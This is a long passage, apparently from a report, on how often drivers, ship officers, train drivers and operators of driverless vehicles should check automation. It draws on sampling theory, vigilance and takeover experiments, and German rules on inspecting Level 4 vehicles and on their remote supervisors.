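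A check is useful only if a problem is already under way. The chance of that at any moment is at most λτ, so a check can save at most λτ*H* on average. With the numbers above, this falls below one cent once silent problems occur less than about once in 1.7 million hours, and no checking interval is worthwhile for problems rarer than that. Checks are also hard to justify for very fast problems, because τ is small and a check will hardly ever find one under way.

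The cost of a check also includes the mistakes it causes. If one check in 10,000 leads the driver to grab the wheel unnecessarily, at an average cost of €100, the cost of a check doubles and the best interval between checks grows by about 40%. Drivers also bear the whole cost of interrupting their reading, while insurers and people in other cars bear much of the cost of a crash. Without a rule, drivers will therefore probably check less often than would be best for everyone, which is a decent argument for having one.

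### What sampling theory adds

In the 1950s and 1960s, John Senders studied how often people need to check a changing signal by asking them to watch several dials and report when a pointer crossed a threshold. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, in *Expectancy or Salience?*, describe the main result as a nearly linear relationship between the attention people gave a dial and the bandwidth of its signal, roughly how fast it could change. Senders explained this with the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. If the fastest part of a signal repeats *W* times a second, an observer needs at least 2*W* evenly spaced samples a second to reconstruct it.

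Applied to driving, this would mean checking at least every half hour if the weather turns from good to bad and back within an hour. But the theorem is about reconstructing a signal, and a driver has to find out about a change before it causes harm. Somebody who checked every half hour might later describe the afternoon's weather accurately, yet have spent 25 minutes travelling through snow that the system could not handle. The interval therefore has to depend on τ as well as on how fast conditions change.

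Senders did not assume that people look at perfectly regular intervals. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter describe a "random constrained" model alongside the periodic one in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*. The comparison of regular and random checks above is a much cruder version of that contrast.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, took the cost of looking into account in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970). The paper uses Bayesian decision theory to work out how long the supervisor of a process should wait between looks, assuming that they reset the controls each time using the best information they have. Before looking, the supervisor works out what they would do after each possible observation, averages the benefits according to how likely each observation is, and compares the result with the cost of looking. The square-root formula is a simple, related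 method for a driver whose only decision is whether to take over.

People do not follow the optimal strategy very closely. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had participants predict a randomly varying signal, with a cost for each sample and a penalty for errors. The participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best. This is weak evidence that drivers will check too often, because the participants had no competing activity, such as watching a film. Experiments that include one are a better guide.

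Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even somebody who samples optimally will miss some events, so a missed event does not by itself show that the person was complacent. In the model above, a driver who checks every minute still fails to catch 42% of medium problems in time. If a law required one check a minute, a court could not infer from a crash that the driver had skipped a check.

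### Ships: an alarm for the officer and a check on the autopilot

Some transport rules already set intervals for checks, and ships have separate intervals for the person on watch and the machine. *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, covers the alarm for the person. It says the alarm should run whenever the ship's automatic heading or track control is on, unless the master inhibits it.

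The system stays silent for between 3 and 12 minutes, and only the master can change the setting. A draft technical standard, IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), lists settings of 3, 6 and 12 minutes. When the time is up, a light flashes on the bridge. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds there. After another 15 seconds an alarm wakes the master or a backup officer, and 90 seconds later one sounds for other crew members. With the longest setting, it can take 12 and a half minutes for anyone off the bridge to learn that the officer has collapsed.

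In 12 minutes, a ship at 15 knots covers about three nautical miles and a car at 130 km/h covers 26 kilometres. The ship's 12-minute interval would be far too long for a car on a busy motorway, and even on a ship it does not indicate how often somebody should look at the sea.

A single action by the officer resets the alarm, and the reset buttons must be in places with a proper view out. A reset therefore shows that somebody was able to press a button where they could have looked out, but not that they looked or that the autopilot was on course. That is enough for the alarm's purpose, which IMO gives as detecting an officer incapacitated by, for example, illness or a hijacking. It would not be enough if the alarm were used as a model for checking the automation.

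The officers' watchkeeping rules are a much better model. The officer in charge must make "regular checks" that the autopilot is steering the correct course, and must test it manually at least once a watch, often every four hours. The officer must also compare the compasses frequently and check the ship's position by independent means at appropriate intervals when using an electronic chart system in coastal waters. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Deck Oral Exam Syllabus* (2024) reprints the rules for British candidates.

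These checks compare the machine with independent sources of information, because an autopilot following a faulty compass will appear normal on its own display. A driver does the same by comparing the screen with the view through the windscreen, but not by only confirming that the system symbol is green.

The manual test shows that the ship can still switch to manual steering and that the officer knows how. A car could run a similar test by handing over to the driver once an hour. But every handover carries some risk, so if the system rarely needs one, hourly tests might add more risk than they remove.

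The law therefore requires a regular check on a ship's autopilot, but the ship must also maintain a lookout at all times, so the rules offer no precedent for letting somebody read between checks. Under the rules, it is "highly dangerous" to let a situation develop in which an officer using automatic steering is alone and has to interrupt the lookout to take emergency action.

### Trains: proving that the driver is awake

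Train drivers are checked at much shorter intervals. European rules require a device that detects whether the driver is active, warns them if not, and then brakes the train. The permitted time without any action can range from 5 to 60 seconds, and the railway company has to define and justify the value (European Union, 2025). Holding down a pedal or button continuously also triggers the device after at most 60 seconds, so a constant weight, like those Chinese drivers hung on their steering wheels, would not defeat it.

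The American rule, available from FindLaw, depends on speed. An "alerter" must give the engineer a warning after

interval in seconds = 2400 / speed in miles per hour

with a tolerance of ten seconds. At 60 mph the interval is 40 seconds, and at 30 mph it is 80. Below 20 mph the rule switches to a fixed interval of about two minutes. The formula amounts to one warning every two-thirds of a mile, or a little over a kilometre. An engineer who moves the throttle or a brake handle, or sounds the horn or bell, restarts the clock.

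Measuring the interval between checks by distance makes good sense for cars, because roadworks and missing barriers are found at particular places. By the cost formula too, if silent problems are tied to the road, driving twice as fast doubles the rate at which the car meets them and halves the time before they cause harm, so the best interval is half as long. Under the American formula, the interval would be about 30 seconds at 130 km/h and 64 seconds at 60 km/h.

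The alerter shows that somebody has moved a control, but this can be weak evidence that the engineer is even awake. In August 1990, a freight train failed to stop at a signal near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and three people died in the collision that followed. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) suggested that the engineer might have reset the alerter without fully waking up. A warning light, bright enough for a sleeper to see with closed eyes, flickered for about ten seconds before the alarm sounded, and touching the wiper switch would have reset the timer. The board wanted the industry to look into alerters that require a response that takes thought.

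In August 2014, two Union Pacific freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing two crew members. The crew of one train had fallen asleep. NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* names an automatic horn sequencer as a contributing factor, because it kept the alerter from working. The alerters were reacting to automated events "as if they had been human inputs", as the board's acting chairman put it in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Issues Urgent Safety Recommendations to Ensure Alertness Devices Work as Intended* (2015). A driver check in a car would fail in the same way if it counted an automatic seat adjustment, or a video starting its next episode, as a sign that the driver was present.

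A device that checks at fixed intervals also misses lapses shorter than the interval. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) recommended that the railway Tranz Rail revise its vigilance device to protect better against short microsleeps, and the company accepted the recommendation.

None of these devices checks that the train's brakes work, that the signal ahead is green or that the track is clear, and they don't need to, because the driver is already supposed to be watching for those things. A Level 3 driver isn't expected to watch the road, so a vigilance device in a car would show only that the driver was awake.

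In January 2016, the UN working group on automated steering discussed how often a car should check for signs of driver activity, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposals concerning driver availability* (2016). Sweden's delegate had mentioned limits of 10 or 20 seconds. A compromise proposal would have required only one action every 15 minutes, which could be as minor as adjusting the air conditioning. Sweden then wanted 5 minutes, and the Dutch delegate thought 15 was too long. The 30-second rule in Regulation 157 is much stricter than the compromise, but both test the driver, not the driving system.

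A car could get closer to a real check by asking a question that only someone looking at the road could answer, such as the colour of the vehicle in front. The answer would be the kind of thinking response the NTSB wanted, and the car could verify it with its own cameras. A correct answer would show that the driver had looked, but the car can only ask about things it has detected, so it could not test whether the driver had noticed a lorry that its sensors missed.

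## What experiments show about people who watch or check automation

The interval calculation assumed that drivers see the problem when they look up and can take over within about five seconds. Experimenters have tested both assumptions, usually while studying something else. They have let automation drive people in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads, then made it fail or issue a takeover request. Few have studied periodic checks directly, so much of the evidence comes from research on constant supervision and takeover requests.

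### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps for two hours and report when it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

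Automation causes complacency, the failure to check a machine that usually works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer, manage fuel and watch engine gauges in a simplified flight simulation. An automated system handled most of the gauge faults. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability switched between good and poor every ten minutes, they caught 82%. People whose only job was to watch the gauges did well throughout.

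That last result is encouraging for supervising drivers, who have no other task, but worrying for anyone expected to check a car while reading. In a 1996 follow-up by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in half an hour. People who had several tasks were less likely to catch the failure if it happened in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers in three test-track experiments. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car. That car then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Telling drivers explicitly about the system's limits and their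 own responsibility did not prevent these crashes either.

With 76 drivers, the true share who crash could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. A garbage bag is also a weaker test than a car, since a driver might reasonably decide to run over it. But even 19% is a lot of crashes for people who were doing what the reminders asked. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers seeing the object but expecting the car to deal with it, and so not understanding that they had to act.

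Most of these drivers would have appeared to be supervising well by the hand and eye measures in Regulation 171. Emma Tivesten and others from the same research group later looked for warning signs before the conflict. Drivers who went on to crash tended to look at the road too little or stare fixedly at the middle of it, and were slow to respond to reminders. These findings give some support to the proposal to warn drivers whose gaze has not moved for a long time.

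### Assisted driving on real roads

Victor and colleagues staged failures once in half an hour, but current Level 2 cars need help much more often on rural roads. UDV's *Assisted Driving Functions (L2) on rural roads* (2026) describes tests by the German insurers' accident researchers and their Austrian and Swiss partners. Test drivers took three electric cars round a 232-kilometre loop near Lake Constance, about two-thirds of it on rural roads. They called out whenever they had to intervene, the system failed, or the car did something they would not have done. They called out 262 times in about 24 hours of driving, or once every five and a half minutes.

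Of these events, 139 happened on rural roads. The two most common, with 24 cases each, were crossing towards oncoming traffic in a bend and leaving the road in a bend. On a criticality scale from 0 to 10, drivers rated them 5.4 and 4.7 on average. Other events were merely annoying, such as a car failing to detect that a speed limit had ended, which drivers rated 1.6 on average.

The steering assistance sometimes switched itself off in a bend without alerting the driver. In other cases the notice appeared only as the assistance switched off, which repeatedly surprised the test drivers, even though their job was to watch the system.

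The researchers then rebuilt three such situations on a test track. Participants followed another car for about 15 laps. In two scenarios, the cars sped up so that the participant's car left its lane in a bend, and in the third, the lead car swerved around a cyclist at the last moment. Well over half of the participants made errors, such as reacting late or leaving the lane. They had received few hands-off warnings beforehand, so they had again seemed to be supervising properly. Some believed they had handed responsibility to the car.

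UDV clearly advises against general use of these systems on rural roads. The cars had systems approved under the older Regulation 79, so newer ones may do better. The result doesn't carry over directly to motorways, which suit the systems better, but a system that fails less often also gives the driver less practice at catching its failures. UDV also cites two American field studies from 2024 in which drivers changed their behaviour as they got used to partial automation and often knowingly pushed the systems to their limits.

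People can also find it harder to handle failures in a more capable system. In a 2014 Swedish simulator study, Strand and colleagues made cars brake too little or not at all behind a slower vehicle. Drivers coped worse when the car had been controlling both steering and speed than when it had been controlling only speed.

### Coming back when the car asks

A driver who has been reading has to look up, find the wheel and work out what is going on. Despite its name, the takeover time that most studies report usually doesn't measure how long this takes.

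Yan and colleagues ran a meta-analysis of the 38 studies behind their checklist. They counted a takeover as complete when the driver first turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10%. They also compared takeover requests caused by something stationary, such as a broken-down car, with those caused by something moving, such as a vehicle that suddenly brakes.

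| Average across studies | Stationary cause | Moving cause |
|---|---|---|
| First hand on the wheel | 1.8 s | 2.3 s |
| Takeover time | 2.5 s | 2.3 s |
| Hardest braking or acceleration | 4.4 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² |
| Time to collision | 3.3 s | 2.4 s |

Drivers took over slightly faster when the cause of the takeover was moving, but they braked harder and came closer to a collision. Experts interviewed by Yan and colleagues thought that drivers in these situations braked early to give themselves time to decide what to do. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the driver is having difficulty.

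Yan and colleagues also report braking and steering times separately. Drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to steer when the cause of the takeover request was stationary and 4.6 seconds when it was moving. As defined, these times start when a hand reaches the wheel, which would put the first steering about five to seven seconds after the request. That is hard to reconcile with a takeover time of about 2.5 seconds. The averages draw on different sets of studies, some of which may have started the clock at the request. Either way, drivers start steering well after their hands reach the wheel.

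Drivers can reach for the wheel quickly because doing so doesn't require them to understand the traffic. Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021), in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time during Takeover*, cite an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which distracted drivers were physically ready almost at once but took over considerably worse than undistracted drivers.

The danger can continue after a driver first responds to a hazard. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study with 38 drivers, measured the time from the driver's first steering or pedal input until the car had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. This time averaged about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and 8.6 seconds when a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. Practice may explain part of the difference, because drivers seem to have faced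 the pedestrian first. Whether the driver had been chatting, doing a memory task or doing nothing made no significant difference to this time.

Averages also hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. A much larger meta-analysis, by Bo Zhang and colleagues in 2019, covered 129 studies and 520 takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a long tail of slow ones. A car that starts to stop itself ten seconds after the request would do so before the slowest of these takeovers. According to Yan and colleagues' summary, Zhang's group found faster takeovers when drivers had their hands free, had been doing a task that didn't occupy their eyes, had practised, or got a request they could hear or feel. Drivers were also faster when they had less time, so a short takeover time partly reflects how urgent the experimenters made the situation.

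### The Delft study

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied how much time drivers need after taking over. They tested 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Seven seconds before it would reach crashed vehicles ahead, it signalled the driver to take over. The driver then had to overtake them and return to the right-hand lane.

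Each driver did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of mental load. The load came from a task in which drivers watched a moving box and pressed a button when its position matched the current target, the previous position or the one before that, depending on the level.

No drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision, and felt less safe and less satisfied. Mental load had a weaker effect. It brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Traffic density therefore mattered more than mental load for the design of a takeover request.

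Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to the relationship between how long drivers took to take over and how long they would have liked:

preferred time = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

Drivers who took two seconds to take control wanted nearly eight seconds of warning, and those who took four and a half wanted ten, the minimum wait under Regulation 157. Performance levelled off once drivers had five or six seconds left after taking control. The warning times drivers wanted reflect comfort more than safety, since every driver avoided the crash with seven seconds of warning.

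This suggests that five seconds is a reasonable guess for takeover time in the interval calculation, but only for people who know that something is wrong. The Delft drivers had a request to take over, a message on the windscreen and a visible collision. A driver who looks up without being prompted has to notice the problem first.

The result also depends on the drivers being alert. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Feldhütter and others in which tired drivers, given five seconds, braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones.

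### Fatigue and the effort of doing nothing

Tiredness is hard to avoid when the car does all the driving. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) tested 23 drivers on a track in Stuttgart in a prototype based on a VW Golf. Each person drove by hand, supervised the car at Level 2 and rode in it at Level 3, for 17 minutes each time, in varying order. Speeds were much lower than on a motorway, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends. At Level 3, the researchers told participants that the car would ask them in advance if they had to take over.

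The researchers measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and asked participants about workload and sleepiness. On a 100-point questionnaire, workload was 11 points lower at Level 3 than at Level 2 and 14 points lower than in manual driving. Sleepiness was 0.8 points higher at Level 3 than in manual driving, on a scale that runs to about nine. The EEG results were consistent with these ratings, showing more of the slow alpha waves linked to drowsiness and less of the theta activity linked to mental effort.

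These differences are modest, but they appeared after only 17 minutes. The comparison with Level 2 is less clear, because the researchers reported significant differences in sleepiness and EEG only between Level 3 and manual driving. Participants were also new to automation and had nothing to do. Watching a good film might have kept them more awake, but it would also have made them less attentive to the road.

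Azimi and colleagues found signs that watching can itself be tiring. Drivers who did a memory task while the car drove rated the drive as less mentally demanding (2.7, against 3.9 with no task) and less of an effort. The researchers had expected both the memory task and a conversation to be harder than doing nothing. Skin-conductance responses, small bursts of sweating that accompany arousal, fell from about five per drive to two. Blood oxygen in the front of the brain, measured with a headband, was also lower in two of the conditions with a task.

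The researchers suggest that a driver with nothing to do has to stay alert for a rare event, and that a structured task relieves the tension this creates. They also suggest that participants may have neglected the task and watched the road instead.

The number of skin responses fell, but the number per minute did not change significantly, so part of the drop may come from differences in how long the drives lasted. The workload ratings do not have this problem, but they come from a simulator in which every drive ended in a takeover, and anybody would be tense waiting for one. Figalová and colleagues' participants, who had little reason to expect trouble, got sleepy instead.

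Both studies are still evidence against the idea that a driver who does nothing stays rested and ready to take over. For Level 2, the law requires this inactivity anyway. For Level 3, the results modestly support letting drivers do something and interrupting them now and then, but only if they respond properly to the interruptions.

### Looking up when prompted

Zhenji Lu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a periodic check in *Beyond mere take-over requests* (2019). They had 41 people do a task on a screen while a simulated car drove itself towards zebra crossings. In one drive the car gave only a takeover request, five seconds before it would have hit a pedestrian. In another it first gave a "monitoring request" 12 seconds before the crossing, asking the driver to look at the road. If pedestrians then crossed, the takeover request followed seven seconds later.

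The drivers looked up when the car prompted them. They also responded faster to the takeover request, kept a larger margin to the pedestrian, reported a lower workload and trusted the system more. The result is encouraging because the prompt depended only on a crossing coming up, not on whether the car could detect somebody about to cross. A car could also prompt drivers to look before roadworks, junctions or tunnels on its map, even if its sensors might misread what is there.

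Lu and colleagues then tested a silent failure. In a third drive, the car asked the driver to monitor and a pedestrian crossed, but the takeover request never came. Drivers reacted later and came closer to the pedestrian than when the request had followed, although they had been told to look, had several seconds to do so, and the pedestrian was in plain view. Some seem to have waited for the takeover request, much like the drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track who watched the obstacle and expected the car to handle it.

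A prompted check would therefore need a clear instruction about what to do next, and drivers would probably need some practice in taking over without a request. These drivers may have learned from the earlier drives that a request always follows. Drivers on the road would learn this much more thoroughly from years of correct requests.

The attention a warning draws also fades. Liang and colleagues describe research on two-stage warnings, in which a first signal prepares the driver and a second prompts them to act. In a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a seven-second gap between the signals worked best. With nine seconds, drivers began to turn back to their other task. The warnings in Pakdamanian and colleagues' simulator study came about 40 seconds ahead and still helped, so the best gap depends on what drivers are supposed to do after the first signal.

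### How long a look has to last

A driver may not learn much from a check of three or four seconds. In 2017, Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic from the driver's seat, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. The participants then placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

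This is a hard test. A short look should be enough to check for snow or other lasting conditions, since the driver does not need to know the speed of six other cars. The experiment is more worrying for judging whether the car's behaviour fits the traffic, and for takeovers. A driver who looks up for three seconds, sees something wrong and grabs the wheel may still not know whether the next lane is free.

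Cameras that track eye movements may be able to measure whether a person has looked at the road well enough to understand it. Zhou and colleagues used recordings from 32 people who had watched 33 driving clips and rebuilt the scenes. In about half of the clips, a vehicle braked hard and the viewer also had to choose whether to brake, swerve or do nothing. The researchers trained a model to predict, from eye movements alone, how accurately each person had understood the scene. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the real scores, where 1 is perfect.

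This is much more informative than a timer that stops after a 200-millisecond glance, but the data come from 29 men and 3 women in their twenties, sitting in front of a monitor with a laboratory eye tracker. The model has to work with a dashboard camera, with sunglasses and with older drivers before anyone could write it into a rule.

No experiment seems to have put drivers of a Level 3 car on a fixed schedule of checks, such as every minute or every five minutes, and then staged a fault that the car did not announce. The interval model predicts that drivers would catch a medium-speed problem 58% of the time if they checked every minute and 18% of the time if they checked every five minutes. If those figures are right, about 22 drivers per group, with one unannounced fault each, would usually be enough to show the difference. For slow problems, the predicted rates are 94% and 78%, so the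 experiment would need about 73 drivers per group. A research group that can run a test-track study with 106 people could manage this.

### From staged failures to real ones

Simulators let researchers stage a crash without hurting anybody, but drivers who cannot get hurt may take more risks. Drivers in a simulator that doesn't move also can't feel the jolts and swerves that would alert them to a burst tyre, so these experiments may understate how well people notice one. Simulators are usually better for comparing two conditions than for predicting how many seconds a driver will need to respond on a real road.

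Studies in real cars have found a similar pattern. Participants on the test tracks kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road and still made mistakes. Takeover times from real driving can look better. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers, reported by four manufacturers, that took between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But these drivers were most likely test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone answering email would take over. Even test drivers' attention can lapse badly, as in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

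The larger problem is that critical events are common in simulator experiments but unusual in real traffic, as Figalová and colleagues point out. The studies in this section differ a lot in how often such events occur.

| Study | Drivers and setting | How often something happened |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 57, simulator | A takeover request after 30 to 60 s of automated driving, nine times |
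| Azimi and colleagues | 38, simulator | A takeover request in each of six drives |
| Victor and colleagues | 106, test track | One conflict after 30 min |
| UDV | Test drivers, public roads | An unstaged event every five and a half minutes |

Only the UDV figure comes from normal traffic, and it describes Level 2 systems used largely on roads they were not built for. There is no comparable figure for silent failures at Level 3. If they happened once in 10,000 hours, one of the rates assumed in the interval calculation, someone using the system for half an hour a day would meet one about every 55 years. The drivers on Victor and colleagues' test track met a conflict after about half an hour of driving, 20,000 times as soon.

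People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when they are looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. For a driver checking a good Level 3 car, faults would be far rarer than one in a hundred.

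The experiments probably overstate how often ordinary drivers would catch a silent failure, because a driver whose checks have found nothing for ten years has learned, correctly, that they almost never will, and will start to skip them or do them without thinking. Airport security deals with the same problem by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images, so that screeners regularly have something to find. A car could occasionally show a false message or a wrong speed limit on its display and record whether the driver notices, though it could not simulate a hazard such as a snowstorm. Drivers would have to know that such tests exist, and the tests would have to be designed so that nobody reacts to one by grabbing the wheel.

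## Checks by operators of driverless vehicles

The clearest legal duties to check a self-driving vehicle periodically fall on companies that run vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat. This may be because drivers tend to stop checking a reliable car, while a company can pay someone to keep checking, write down what to look at and show an inspector the records. Germany sets fixed intervals for some of these duties.

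The driverless vehicles are Level 4 shuttle buses, delivery vans and robotaxis that run in areas an authority has approved. Under German law, the keeper (*Halter*), normally the company that runs the vehicle, is responsible for its condition, including faults a driver might otherwise notice, such as a worn tyre or a loose camera. A technical supervisor, who oversees the vehicle from elsewhere, decides what to do when, for example, a lorry blocks the road and the only way past is across a solid line.

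### The morning check and the 90-day inspection

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV), a 2022 ordinance from the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr), requires an extended departure check every day before service starts. It begins with a test drive to activate the vehicle's systems. Staff then check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres and wheels, chassis, electronic safety systems with their sensors, and mechanical safety systems.

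The vehicle needs a full inspection every 90 days, counted from the day of registration. The ordinance sets this interval, but the content of the inspection is left to the manufacturer's operating manual. The vehicle must also pass a general inspection, the roadworthiness test for all German cars, every six months. An ordinary new car is first tested after three years and then every two years.

The people who do the daily checks and the full inspections need a master craftsman's certificate in vehicle mechanics, or a degree or technician's diploma in a field such as electrical engineering plus three years' work with motor vehicles. They must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and submit a certificate of good conduct. Anyone who drives the vehicle manually needs the right class of licence.

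The keeper must record each full inspection, including every defect and repair, and give the results on request to the federal motor transport authority (KBA), which approves the vehicles, or to the authority that approved the operating area. Reports on maintenance, full inspections and "further examinations" must be signed. The ordinance does not list the morning check among these, so it is unclear whether a check that finds nothing needs a signed report. The keeper must delete the reports after six months, so the file usually holds only the last two full inspections.

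These checks suit faults that develop in the vehicle itself. For example, a pothole might loosen the bracket of a forward camera so that it points one degree to the side. At a distance of 50 metres, the vehicle would then place objects almost 90 centimetres from their true position, about a quarter of a lane's width. The vehicle may detect this by comparing the camera with its other sensors. If not, a technician on the test drive might notice that the vehicle no longer keeps to the middle of the lane, or find the loose bracket afterwards.

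Operators' checks can measure a camera's angle, but they cannot detect lanes that a road crew moves later in the day. Most drivers in the seat can see the cones marking such a change but have no way to measure the camera's angle.

A fault that only the full 90-day inspection can reveal goes undetected for 45 days on average, in which time a shuttle that covers 200 kilometres a day travels 9,000 kilometres. The inspection is therefore useful mainly for detecting wear and slow drift. The morning check or the vehicle's own diagnostics must detect any fault that could cause a crash within a week.

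### Is the 90-day cycle worth keeping?

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants to abolish the fixed cycle for full inspections. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026) calls the cycle disproportionate because driverless vehicles continuously monitor their software and sensors and detect defects early. The morning check already covers wear. The ordinance also does not specify what the full inspection involves. The manufacturer's manual has to do that, so Bitkom would let the manufacturer set the interval too.

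Bitkom also objects to the daily test drive, arguing that it adds traffic without improving safety when the software confirms that everything works. Its proposed wording would let the keeper verify the system by either automated self-diagnosis or a test drive.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2022), the draft sent to the upper house of parliament with reasons attached, justifies the 90-day interval between checks only as a compromise between the high safety demands on these systems and an effort that keepers can reasonably bear. It does not explain why 60 or 180 days would be a worse compromise. The departure check, by contrast, has a precedent in the similar check for buses.

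A better argument for keeping some inspection independent of the vehicle's own diagnostics is that self-diagnosis finds only the faults its designers anticipated. A vehicle with a fault they did not foresee will pass its own test every morning. Ships' officers have to compare their compasses with one another for the same reason.

Bitkom considers the 90-day inspection unnecessary partly because people examine the vehicle every morning, but it would also let software replace the part of the morning check in which a person sees the vehicle move. Either change might be harmless alone. If a legislature made both, staff would still look at the tyres and brakes, but the driving system might go for months without anyone testing it independently, depending on the manufacturer's manual.

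The weak point of the current rule is its fixed interval of 90 days between checks. The interval is the same for a shuttle that runs 20 hours a day as for one that spends most of the week in a depot, and the same for a maker's first model as for one with ten years of clean records. An interval in kilometres that grew longer with good results would fit the risk better.

To set such an interval, a regulator would need to know how often the full inspection finds something the vehicle had missed. Neither Bitkom nor the ministry gives a figure in its arguments about the cycle, but one would not be hard to get. A fleet of 75 vehicles goes through about 300 full inspections a year, and if none of them revealed a missed fault, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Keepers already have to write the necessary reports, but they must delete them after six months, which seems wasteful.

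Bitkom also objects to section 13's demand for a master craftsman or engineer, which it considers an artificial cause of staff shortages. It would accept a trained mechatronics technician who has completed the manufacturer's course. It also points out that private owners could not meet these duties. The ministry accounted for this by assuming that no private citizens would be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future. If people start buying Level 4 cars, either the morning check will have to be dropped or a garage will have to do it for them, and the garage option seems unlikely to become common.

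The cycle of checks remains in force for now. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) amended the AFGBV in May, but only its section on trials. The KBA can now exempt test vehicles from the general vehicle construction rules, a change Bitkom had supported. The Bundesregierung's *Verordnung zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), sent to the upper house in August to reduce transport bureaucracy, amends 17 sets of rules but not the AFGBV. A wider revision may still come. In April 2026 the company MOTOR Ai registered the revision of the autonomous driving law and its ordinance as a lobbying interest, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026).

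### The technical supervisor

A driverless vehicle can pass its morning check and still encounter a situation later in the day that it cannot handle. The technical supervisor is then responsible for helping it continue or keeping it safely at a standstill.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill behind Germany's autonomous driving law, defines the supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres for it. The keeper can do the job or appoint someone else. The bill gives the supervisor four duties:

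- Release an alternative manoeuvre when the vehicle asks for one and supplies enough data to judge it.
- Deactivate the driving function immediately when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary.
- Assess the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any safety measures they call for.
- Contact the passengers immediately, and secure the scene, when the vehicle has put itself into a minimal-risk state.

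Each duty is triggered by something the vehicle does. According to the explanatory memorandum, the supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, and the task is an *Evidenzkontrolle*, roughly a check for evident signs. The supervisor must still be ready at any time to deactivate the vehicle or release a manoeuvre. This closely resembles the Level 3 driver's readiness to take over, but the supervisor does not steer and usually has more time.

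For example, when a vehicle comes up behind a crashed car on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, it may not cross the line by itself. It stops, proposes to drive round the car on the opposite side, and sends the supervisor its data. The supervisor looks at the scene and releases the manoeuvre, and the vehicle carries it out. The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, as far as the vehicle supports this, but the vehicle must check it. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and enter or stay in the minimal-risk state. Other examples in the memorandum are a traffic light stuck on red and a slow drive to the next lay-by so that passengers can get out.

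The supervisor's role does not include preventing collisions. The memorandum excludes from it any disturbance that arises and must be resolved at short notice while the vehicle is moving, because the vehicle must handle these alone within its approved area. The vehicle must also detect when it reaches its limits and stop safely if the radio link breaks.

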